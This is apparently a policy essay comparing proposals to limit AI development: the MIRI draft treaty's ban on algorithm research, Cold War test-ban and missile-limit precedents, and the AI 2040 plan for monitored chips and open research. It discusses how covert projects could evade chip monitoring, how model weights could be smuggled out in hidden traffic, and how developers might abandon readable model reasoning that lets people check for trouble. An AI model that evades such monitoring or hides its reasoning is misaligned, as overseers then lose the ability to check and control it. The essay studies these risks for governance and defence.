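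Governments and scientists have restricted research before. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, including a private citizen working alone. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) cited several such cases and concluded that banning AI research was "only a little crazy".

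The precedents give less reason to expect such a ban to last. American courts never settled whether the government can make privately discovered nuclear information secret. The main case, a 1979 dispute over an article about the hydrogen bomb, ended when the government dropped it. The government also used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, but stopped doing so in 1996. Governments ran nuclear weapons research, as Scher acknowledged, whereas private companies do most AI research and would lose far more money from a ban.

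### The case for banning research

Without a research ban, a training limit fails after a few years unless inspectors examine smaller and smaller machines. A ban restricts what some thousands of specialists may work on, while a treaty without one may have to monitor home computers. On this argument, the ban is the less intrusive choice, even for someone who dislikes any restriction on science.

A ban can also do a lot of good even if some researchers break it. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and colleagues, and few could get all three by working in secret. If a ban reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed would fit under the limit after about 17.5 years rather than 4.2, giving alignment researchers about 13 more years to work.

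Secret projects would also have to rediscover what they could otherwise have learned from other people's published research. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. One LessWrong participant argued that most scientific progress in the last 200 years came from people giving away their insights this way.

Finally, the ban covers discoveries that could make a training limit ineffective. If researchers found an approach to AI that needed little computation, counting chips would no longer protect anyone. Scher and colleagues note that modern AI systems learn from data far less efficiently than humans do, which suggests that somebody could find much better algorithms.

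These arguments strongly support the view that a treaty which limits computation for decades needs some way to slow algorithmic progress. It is less clear how much a research ban would slow a determined government, because that depends on whether other governments could catch it breaking the ban.

### How inspectors would check on researchers

Scher and colleagues hope to track people, because few people do this work at the highest level. They counted 2,708 contributors in the published reports of six leading developers, and estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

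American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and track where they work. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Each government would have an agency that kept in touch with its researchers and punished violations. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation.

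Inspectors would also get some evidence from legal training runs. If a developer's code contained a method that was not on the approved list, somebody had probably done banned research. The technical body would also test whether new models were better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation. These tests could reveal discoveries that had spread to declared projects, but not a discovery that a government had kept to itself.

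In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and have strong precedent, but they also name progress in algorithms as one of the core difficulties of verification. Both can be right, because the chance that somebody reports a secret project depends heavily on its size. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 300 people would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposure that year, compared with about 5 per cent for a team of five. If those five people were working on a new approach with ordinary computers, there would also be no large cluster to detect from satellite images or electricity use.

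Some of the draft's terms would weaken these methods further. The draft lets the home government sit in on interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and a Chinese or American scientist is unlikely to expose a state project in front of a government official. Private interviews would help, but governments would worry about losing military secrets or having their scientists recruited as spies.

In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He feared that both governments might set aside some chips and a few top scientists before monitoring began. He also warned that inspectors could no longer verify the ban by tracking people if AI systems did most of the research. They would then have to find out what every capable model was being used for, including models that were already legal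 to run.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously able to advance superintelligence much through their own work. In the 2026 discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that AI companies seemed close to automating AI research and development. If so, a ban that relies on interviews with humans is becoming less effective while governments are still deciding whether to negotiate one.

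### What outside scientists would no longer see

Today a university scientist can read about a new training method, try it on a small model and publish an objection if the method looks dangerous. Under the draft, she could go to prison for publishing the same work, depending on the penalties her country chose. The technical body would receive controlled research and send the council reports on researchers, with as much as possible kept confidential. The director-general could publish detailed results of model tests only if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

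This would make it hard for outsiders to judge the treaty itself. Suppose the technical body lowered the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because algorithms had improved. A scientist in Kenya could not independently check whether the improvement was real or whether the United States and China wanted to hold back other countries' companies. The draft already concentrates rule-making, and the ban could therefore concentrate knowledge as well.

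The loss would be smaller if the ban worked, because there would be less secret progress to miss. Outside scientists could still run existing open-weight models, look for flaws and publish what they found. Secrecy would do more damage if governments let a few laboratories continue frontier research in secret. Outside scientists could not then warn about a dangerous method, and safety researchers would have fewer people checking their work. Drafters could reduce the damage by requiring laboratories to publish test results and safety findings even when the training method stays secret, though some findings would reveal part of the method.

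### The 2026 dispute over publication

The AI 2040 proposal favours open research on algorithms. The sharpest exchange about this on LessWrong began when one participant objected that if researchers kept communicating freely, somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would no longer help. The participant wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime. Under this plan, the United States and China would reassure each other by permanently stationing officials and researchers in each other's laboratories.

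One AI 2040 author agreed that such restrictions would have some benefits, but said they would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' evidence that their models are safe. The author was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and someone could find a way to reduce this harm. The critic still disagreed, wanting no new models at all, and thought more research would not persuade people who still doubted the danger.

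The disagreement depends partly on whether development continues. If companies keep building more capable models, outside scrutiny is one of the few checks on them, so secrecy does more harm. If development stops, outsiders have less to scrutinise, and each new publication mostly helps whoever wants to start again. Another participant pointed out that a government can lift secrecy later but cannot withdraw what has already been published. That is a good reason for caution about the most efficient algorithms, where publishing even one by mistake could do serious harm.

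Another participant raised a problem that secrecy does not solve. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run many copies of a superintelligence without the other knowing. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to refuse to use it even when they could not check on each other. This takes far more conviction than keeping to a limit on large data centres, where each side can see that the other is complying.

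The critic largely accepted this, agreeing that if such an algorithm existed, it would be better for only Washington and Beijing to have it, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent. The restrictions were meant to give humanity more time by delaying the discovery, and would not stop the two governments from cheating after it.

The MIRI draft has a similar problem, even though it bans the research instead of moving it into guarded laboratories. If a scientist in Canada found an efficient algorithm by accident, she would report it to her national agency, which would share the report with the technical body and, through it, with the United States and China. The two governments with the most chips would then have the algorithm, and if it worked on sixteen H100s, neither could expect to notice the other using it.

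Drafters could change this without giving up the ban. Agencies could report that somebody had made a dangerous discovery and roughly how much computation it saved, without revealing the method to the technical body or either government. The technical body could then lower the limits in time. But Canada would still have the algorithm, and the United States and China would have to trust Canada to keep it secret and not use it.

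## How the nuclear test ban and missile limits moved the arms race

No treaty has yet limited AI, so nobody knows how quickly developers would move from a limited activity to an unlimited one, but the outcomes of two Cold War nuclear agreements are known. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile. Both times the negotiators regulated what they could check from a distance, and weapons development continued in the areas they left out.

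### Why negotiators left out underground tests

Public pressure for a test ban began with fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion in the open air spreads over long distances. In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to show that governments also hoped a ban on all tests would slow the arms race and discourage more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

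Fallout made open-air tests easy to detect. In September 1949 an American aircraft off the coast of Asia picked up debris from the first Soviet test, and within about two weeks scientists had concluded that the bomb contained plutonium, according to *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a study by the American environmental group NRDC. A well-contained underground test releases no debris, so a distant observer must rely on the shaking of the ground, which can look like an earthquake.

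For the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later used the relation

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the explosive yield in kilotons. A 10-kiloton test registers at about 5.2 and a 1-kiloton test at 4.45. A tester could also muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which might make 10 kilotons look like one.

In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect open-air tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site in doubtful cases. An American participant recalled that the United States would not accept any plan without such visits, in an oral history published by ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories.

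The two governments then spent years arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. American officials first wanted 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article that applies the episode to AI, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from seismology.

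Khrushchev had a military reason to keep inspectors out. If Moscow had let them in, he later wrote, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Americans valued inspection partly because it would open up Soviet society. Moscow knew that inspectors sent to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test would also gather intelligence.

The treaty signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed inspectors to check compliance. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. This gap came from the treaty's terms rather than from the choice to regulate nuclear explosions, which were suited to a complete ban. The two governments could not agree on the inspections needed to ban underground tests as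 well.

### What happened to fallout and to testing

The treaty protected public health by ending open-air testing by its three original parties. A tentative American government study from 2001, which Burr and Montford cite, found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

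Underground tests still released some radioactivity. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry broke through the surface in Nevada, sent a cloud to 8,000 feet and spread particles into Canada. Soviet tests leaked repeatedly. Washington and Moscow raised these incidents in private and followed what a State Department official called a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise them, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013). American officials feared that publicity would strengthen opposition to all testing. The two governments were best placed to report a breach, but both wanted to continue the underground testing that caused it.

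Testing itself continued. The table gives test totals from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and from the NRDC study, which relies on an official Russian list. The table leaves out 28 joint American and British tests.

| | Through 1962 | 1963 | 1964 to the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 43 | 683 (to 1992) |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 (to 1990) |

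Between 1964 and 1970, the United States carried out 314 nuclear tests, more than in all the years before 1963. The Soviet Union averaged about 16 military tests a year before 1963 and roughly 12.5 a year afterward. The later average excludes about 156 tests that served civilian projects, such as digging underground storage cavities or putting out gas-well fires, or that developed explosives for those projects.

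The explosions also became smaller. Soviet tests released about 247 megatons through 1962, most of it in 1961 and 1962, and 38 megatons after 1963. The average test shrank from about 1.1 megatons to under 80 kilotons. That helped people living downwind, but weapon designers could still learn a great deal from small explosions.

The move to underground testing began before the treaty. When the United States resumed testing in September 1961, after a three-year pause, it began with underground tests in Nevada. But the treaty made underground testing routine, as Burr and Montford note, and the politics of ratification helped protect it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

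Historians disagree about whether the ban slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did, because underground tests cost much more. American intelligence analysts concluded in April 1964 that neither cost nor geology would stop a new nuclear power from testing underground. India, Pakistan and North Korea later tested underground, although the expense may have discouraged other countries.

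### How much underground testing stayed hidden

Western seismologists detected most Soviet underground tests. According to Khalturin, Rautian and Richards in *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, 61 of the 340 tests at Semipalatinsk were neither detected by Western networks nor reliably described in the open literature. All but one of the 61 had yields below 20 kilotons, and 15 had yields below one tonne of TNT. About a dozen went off within seconds of another test, which masked them. These figures cover only public science, and secret American networks may have recorded more.

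Observers also raised false alarms. One standard reference book listed 38 events as Soviet nuclear explosions that were something else, mostly or entirely chemical blasts. Khalturin and colleagues defend such lists because an analyst who wants to miss no explosions has to report doubtful cases.

Distance and rock helped keep underground tests secret, and Washington also concealed some of its own, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945--December 1991* acknowledged in 1992. Outsiders had therefore lost the debris and, in some cases, the announcement as sources of information. Seismographs could still show that a test had taken place and roughly how large it was, but not what the bomb was made of, which debris had revealed in 1949.

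Detection has improved since then. The monitoring network for the later ban on all tests, which governments signed in 1996 but have not brought into force, can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The Deep Cuts Commission reports that in February 2026 the network's director said it had recorded two much smaller tremors near China's former test site in June 2020 and could not determine their cause. The unresolved cases are now smaller, but settling them still takes an on-site inspection, which can happen only if the treaty is in force.

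### Why the 1972 agreement counted launchers

Nine years after the test ban, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on strategic missiles, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). For five years it froze the number of fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped launchers on submarines, at 710 and 950. It did not limit bombers or mobile land-based missiles.

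The two governments counted launchers because satellites could see them without any inspector entering either country. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes many months to build and never moves, and a ballistic missile submarine spends a long time in an open shipyard. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

By 1972, American engineers had developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads. A small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one after another, each on a path to its own target. A MIRVed missile fits in an existing silo, so its owner can add warheads without adding a launcher, and a satellite photograph of the closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside.

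In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs. The United States proposed to forbid testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union proposed to forbid production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let its engineers catch up and left the United States unable to verify the ban. The agreement left out MIRVs, again because of the dispute over inspection.

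### How warhead numbers grew

The American force shows the effect most clearly because its number of launchers hardly changed. This table assumes ten warheads on each Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry up to 14, and three on each Minuteman III, a land-based missile. It counts each older missile as one warhead, even though some submarine missiles scattered three warheads around a single target.

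| American missiles | Launchers | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, later given MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Submarine-based, later given MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Other submarine-based | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of warheads that could strike separate targets more than quadrupled on the same 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union had no MIRVed missiles in service in 1972. By June 1979, it had 608 land-based launchers for them and 144 on submarines, according to data the two governments exchanged for the next treaty. Each land-based missile could carry between four and ten warheads, depending on the type.

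The agreement did not cause most of the American growth. The United States had flight-tested both missiles in 1968, put them into service in 1970 and 1971, and planned the larger force before signing. American negotiators accepted a lower launcher limit than the Soviet Union's partly because the United States was ahead in MIRVs. Soviet designers had also begun work on their new missiles before 1972, but the Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s.

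It is harder to know what Moscow would have done without the freeze. It might have dug more silos and put fewer warheads in each. Once the freeze fixed the number of silos, adding warheads to each missile became the obvious way to enlarge the land-based force. But an extra warhead on an existing missile costs much less than a new missile in a new silo, so both governments had a strong reason to choose MIRVs anyway. The freeze probably strengthened a trend that was already under way. It did achieve its aim of stopping Soviet silo construction, which had been rapid until then.

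The trend also worked against the aim of a safer balance. Suppose two states have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If the attacker fired all its missiles, it would destroy at most 500 of the other side's and have none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Both states have the same number of launchers as before, but each now has more reason to fear a first strike.

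### How later treaties changed the count

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs. Satellites still could not show what was inside a silo, so the negotiators used a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. The other side could observe flight tests from ships, aircraft and ground stations. The rule overcounted some missiles, but it let each side count the other's MIRVed missiles without inspectors. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

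The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side under agreed counting rules. The two governments also accepted inspections at missile bases and permanent monitors outside certain missile factories. New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550 warheads and counted those actually on each deployed missile. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to conceal their design. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

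The treaty that counted the warheads on each missile came thirty-eight years after the launcher freeze, and its inspections did not last. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both countries kept to the numerical limits, according to the Quincy Institute. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades (AMC Insights, 2026).

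The problem with the 1972 missile limits came more from the choice to count launchers than from careless wording. The number of launchers is a poor measure of destructive power once a missile can carry ten warheads. Better counting rules fixed part of the problem, but fixing it fully required counting something other than launchers.

### What carries over to AI

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The agreement would be meant to give each government warning, so that neither had to prepare for a surprise. Unlike the MIRI draft, it would not cap the runs.

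He concludes from the test ban that governments can accept an agreement that leaves some cheating undetectable, but have to decide politically how much. This applies well to AI, where the MIRI draft's ceiling of 20 challenge inspections per country a year is the same kind of judgement as Khrushchev's three. Opponents can also exploit whatever doubt remains. Muffled explosions in caverns were a real possibility, but critics of a complete test ban assumed that the evader would find the right geology, dig the cavity and leave no other trace. Critics of a limit on computing could likewise assume that an evader would manage to split a training run between dozens of secret sites and leave no trace.

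Inspection also creates a risk of espionage in AI agreements, and the risk may be greater than in nuclear ones. An inspector who reads a data centre's records to check one training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and how a company organises its research. Daley adds that analysts using AI could extract more from the same records, including old ones. He describes a loop in which one government withholds data for fear of spying, the missing data create doubt, and the other government then demands more access.

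A limit can be blamed for changes that began before it. The United States was already building MIRVs before the missile limits, and companies are already working on better AI algorithms. If capabilities rose after a training limit took effect, some of the rise would therefore have happened anyway, though critics would say that the limit had driven companies from larger runs to better algorithms.

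The comparison with AI is much weaker where the technology differs. A missile silo has one purpose, so a government that gives one up loses no civilian industry, but the same cluster of chips may serve both bank customers and an intelligence agency. Counting chips therefore reveals less about a threat than counting silos did, and to learn more, inspectors have to examine lawful and often secret work. Daley places large data centres between silos, which are recognisable in satellite images, and biotechnology plants, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

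Software is also easier to copy than weapons. Soviet designers could learn from a hidden test at Semipalatinsk, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the material for each bomb and assemble it. A hidden training run produces a working model that its owner can copy at once. The nuclear powers could tolerate 61 poorly documented explosions out of 340, but a single missed training run might matter more than all of them. If inspectors discovered it only after someone had copied the weights, their warning would come too late. An AI agreement would therefore need much faster detection than the test ban did.

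The nuclear agreements also depended partly on each side's ability to destroy the other, which made a small lead in missiles worth little. Daley concedes that AI may offer no such basis for agreement. If the leader expected its advantage to become permanent, it would gain nothing by warning its rival. His proposal therefore depends on both governments believing that a lead would be temporary. Experts disagree about whether it would be, and inspectors can't help settle the question.

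When both governments do want an agreement, Daley suggests monitoring systems that reveal whether a party has complied and as little else as possible. Under New START, warheads were covered with cloth or plastic during inspections, because inspectors only needed to count them. An equivalent for chips would have to confirm the size of a computation without exposing the model or the method. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a determined state.

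Daley also wants both countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of seismologists spent two decades doing this for the comprehensive test ban. An AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed training limit obsolete.

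## Open research with monitored chips: the AI 2040 proposal

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan that would control chips about as tightly as the MIRI draft does. But where MIRI would ban work on better algorithms, the new plan would have companies publish their training code and algorithms and keep building more capable models at a pace agreed between the United States and China. The group is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence goes badly. Its researchers now argue that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

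*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes American leaders make only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. Readers therefore learn little about whether the US government would do any of this, but more about whether the deal could survive cheating by another government.

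### Bringing the chips under joint control

In the story, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it cannot slow AI down alone, because China would carry on. The president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. AI 2040 treats China's acceptance as plausible because Chinese leaders would share many American fears and, being behind, would gain from enforced parity with the US.

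The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a confident Chinese government would accept such an invasive deal to escape a defeat it may not expect. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal.

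The two governments would begin with new chips. Nearly all of the few firms that design and make AI chips are in the United States, China or places that one of the two can pressure. Both governments would tell these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and would post auditors in the factories to check that they do.

They would then look for the chips already in use much as they would under the MIRI draft, by finding the large data centres and tracing the rest through sellers' records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Owners would move these chips into monitored sites, where the other side's auditors could install equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it.

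That equipment is not ready. It would include devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and functions inside the chips themselves. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop. An early test suggests that some parts are harder than they sound. To prove that a rack of machines holds no hidden model, an operator could wipe its memory in front of inspectors. When engineers at Amodo Design tried this, a single rack took about 24 hours to wipe, and more than 100 terabytes were apparently left untouched. Designers may avoid the problem by keeping storage drives out of the racks.

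While monitoring the chips, the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would still train models and sell access to them. In the story, large-scale development stops for about six months in 2029, speeds up in the early 2030s, and pauses again in the middle of the decade, when models are about as capable as the most gifted humans. Billions of copies of these models then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they have little say in the rules.

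### What anyone could read, and what would stay locked up

The plan separates two kinds of monitored data centre. Inference data centres only run finished, approved models to produce answers for customers. Research data centres are for experiments and training runs, and nearly all the openness applies to them.

A research data centre would keep its model weights, some training data and a few technical settings in a database that no human could read directly. Everything else, including code, instructions to the models and the models' written reasoning, would go into a second database, and any of it would become public as soon as someone asked for it. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the same buildings. A professor in Nairobi with enough money could run an experiment on a half-trained frontier model, much as the company's own staff could.

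Letting so much information leave a research data centre makes it harder to protect the model weights stored there. AI 2040 would therefore limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, auction the right to use that connection, and publish a copy of whatever passes through it. Alexander writes that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades.

How well the speed limit prevents theft depends on how much of the connection a thief could use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, or about 32 terabytes a year, a thief with the whole connection could copy it in 23 days. A thief who had to hide the copy in a thousandth of the traffic would need about 63 years. The limit therefore relies on the people and programs that examine the published traffic for hidden data.

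The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, although defenders sometimes have good uses for them. AI 2040 warns that weights in the wrong hands would help covert projects and make misuse easier. The public would use the best models as a service, as most customers do now.

### How openness is meant to spread power

The AI Futures Project wants to prevent both loss of control and concentration of power, as Kokotajlo said when discussing the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast (written up by Rodriguez and Cox). A leading AI company has chips, money and secret methods. If it had to publish the methods, a rival with enough money could buy computing time and build a similar model. AI 2040 predicts that the industry would then resemble car manufacturing, with many producers in many countries, and would otherwise be close to a monopoly.

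Publication would also make it harder for a company, or a government pressuring one, to train a model to favour its own interests without users noticing. If monitors from two rival governments record every step of training and the public can read the record, anyone who suspects this could examine it for evidence. The two governments could still agree to conceal something.

Open research would also improve regulation. When training methods are secret, officials deciding whether a method is safe can consult few informed people outside the company that wants to use it. If the evidence is public, rival companies, academics and courts can judge whether the officials were right, and a company that complains of unfair treatment can show why. Many more researchers could also work on alignment with the newest models.

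AI 2040 also expresses hope that openness would weaken the race. Many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it for signs of trouble. A company might gain an advantage by switching to a faster form of reasoning that nobody can read. If openness let its rivals copy the switch at once, the company would gain little and would have given up a useful safeguard.

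This last argument is weaker than the others. The first company to use a method can profit before its rivals catch up, and scientists like to publish discoveries under their own names, so openness might even attract people to the work. According to a comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author accepted much of this on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

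Another commenter doubted that it could. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data, and its model then seems slightly cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they work out what happened, European and American companies have copied the method. He thought such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would come out ahead. His invented example illustrates a real difficulty. Inspectors can count chips by a fixed procedure, but someone has to judge each new algorithm on its merits, and openness only gives that person better information.

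Openness has other drawbacks. A company has less reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can use for free, so AI 2040 proposes large public subsidies. Companies might also avoid tests likely to embarrass them, since they could not keep the results private. Even with algorithms published, the United States and China would still control the supply of chips and decide who gets a licence. The plan would spread knowledge and the use of AI much more widely than the MIRI draft, but rule-making would be nearly as concentrated.

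### What a covert project would gain

A covert project could also read the published algorithms. One of the plan's authors has estimated how much it would learn under three arrangements. The plan proposes "total research transparency". Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site and release edited reports, but they would sometimes go home and could take ideas with them. "Algorithmic security" would keep them inside for long periods and release little more than an occasional yes or no.

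| Arrangement | Capability progress that leaks to covert projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

All six figures are rough personal judgements, and the team says that it has no security experts. The figures for leaks do follow from a simple sum. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from larger training runs. Under total research transparency, 67 per cent of the first half leaks. The results of larger training runs are contained in the weights, and he expects a thief to get 10 per cent of those. The total is

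0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%,

which he gives as 38 per cent.

His table labels the 67 per cent as the share of algorithms and data "defended", which must be a slip. If 67 per cent were defended, only 33 per cent would leak and the total would be 21.5 per cent. The group's supplement on transparency also gives 67 per cent as the share leaked.

AI 2040 accepts the larger leak because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than covert projects, although leaks are harder to undo than bad rules. The table alone cannot settle whether this is the right choice, because a percentage point of leaked progress can't be compared directly with a percentage point of public knowledge.

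A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that published methods might also improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If someone discovered a way to make such models far more capable with little extra training, total research transparency would make the method available to everyone who had kept a copy.

### Why the plan builds more chips

To reduce leaks, AI 2040 mainly proposes that regulators hold back new algorithms, especially those that are easy to copy, and let capabilities rise mostly through larger training runs. A covert project can learn a method from a website, but it would still need a data centre to carry out larger training runs. If only a fifth of progress came from algorithms and data and the other assumptions stayed the same, the leak under total research transparency would fall from 38 to about 21 per cent.

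More chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computation. If models that reason in readable text needed twice as much computing power to reach the same standard as models that don't, the two governments could ban the unreadable models and make up the difference with more chips. AI 2040 calls this extra computation a safety tax.

AI 2040 acknowledges that the extra chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. It calls them "dry tinder" because companies returning to the race would have far more computing power than when they left it. One author thinks a badly run slowdown that ended this way could be worse than no slowdown.

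One reader proposed instead that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their chips, along with the chip factories and the lithography machines that equip them. He thought the industry would then need 10 to 20 years to recover, which would give governments time to repair a broken agreement. A co-author of the plan replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but that a secret stock of 100,000 chips, which gives its owner little advantage in a world full of data centres, might give a large one in a world that had dismantled them. The reader answered that a secret project would probably be discovered, putting the chance above 70 per cent, and that its chips would wear out after about five years with nowhere to buy more.

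However, inspection gets harder as the number of chips grows. Suppose governments have decided that a covert project becomes dangerous at 100,000 chips. The share of chips that inspectors can leave unaccounted for is then 0.5 per cent if the world has 20 million chips, but only 0.05 per cent if it has 200 million. AI 2040 recognises this and accepts that the state of verification should limit how fast the world adds chips.

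### How many chips could stay hidden

The group and its supporters quote several figures for covert computing power that measure different things. The 1.5 per cent figure is the share of chips existing when the deal begins that inspectors could not trace. An untraced chip might be broken or forgotten in a storeroom rather than part of a covert project.

One author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The group's supplement on covert projects gives an 80 per cent confidence range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for a project that starts a year before the deal and leaves the United States without clear evidence of a violation. The author thinks a secret American project could probably divert about as much, though the group has studied that case less closely. In one version of the story, the covert project has about 500,000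 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is 0.25 per cent of the total, or 0.5 per cent of the half used for AI research and development.

The group thinks a covert project with so few chips would need more than a decade to overtake the monitored projects. It also expects better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, to expose any such project before 2040. The first estimate depends heavily on regulators slowing progress in algorithms, because a covert project short of chips gains the most from methods that need few.

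Evidence on smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Had the deal begun then, inspectors could have missed no more than 30,000 chips if they were to trace 98.5 per cent of them. Even if they had found every legal chip, they would have had to find at least 630,000 of the smuggled ones.

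The seller's records would be a poor guide to smuggled chips, because smuggling depends on false or incomplete records. But these chips may be in large data centres that satellites can see, and Chinese owners might declare them under an amnesty. By 2029, the chips smuggled before 2026 would also be old and few compared with newer ones. The estimate in AI 2040 could therefore be right for 2029, if smuggling has not grown as fast as the supply of chips.

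### Destroying the data centres if the deal fails

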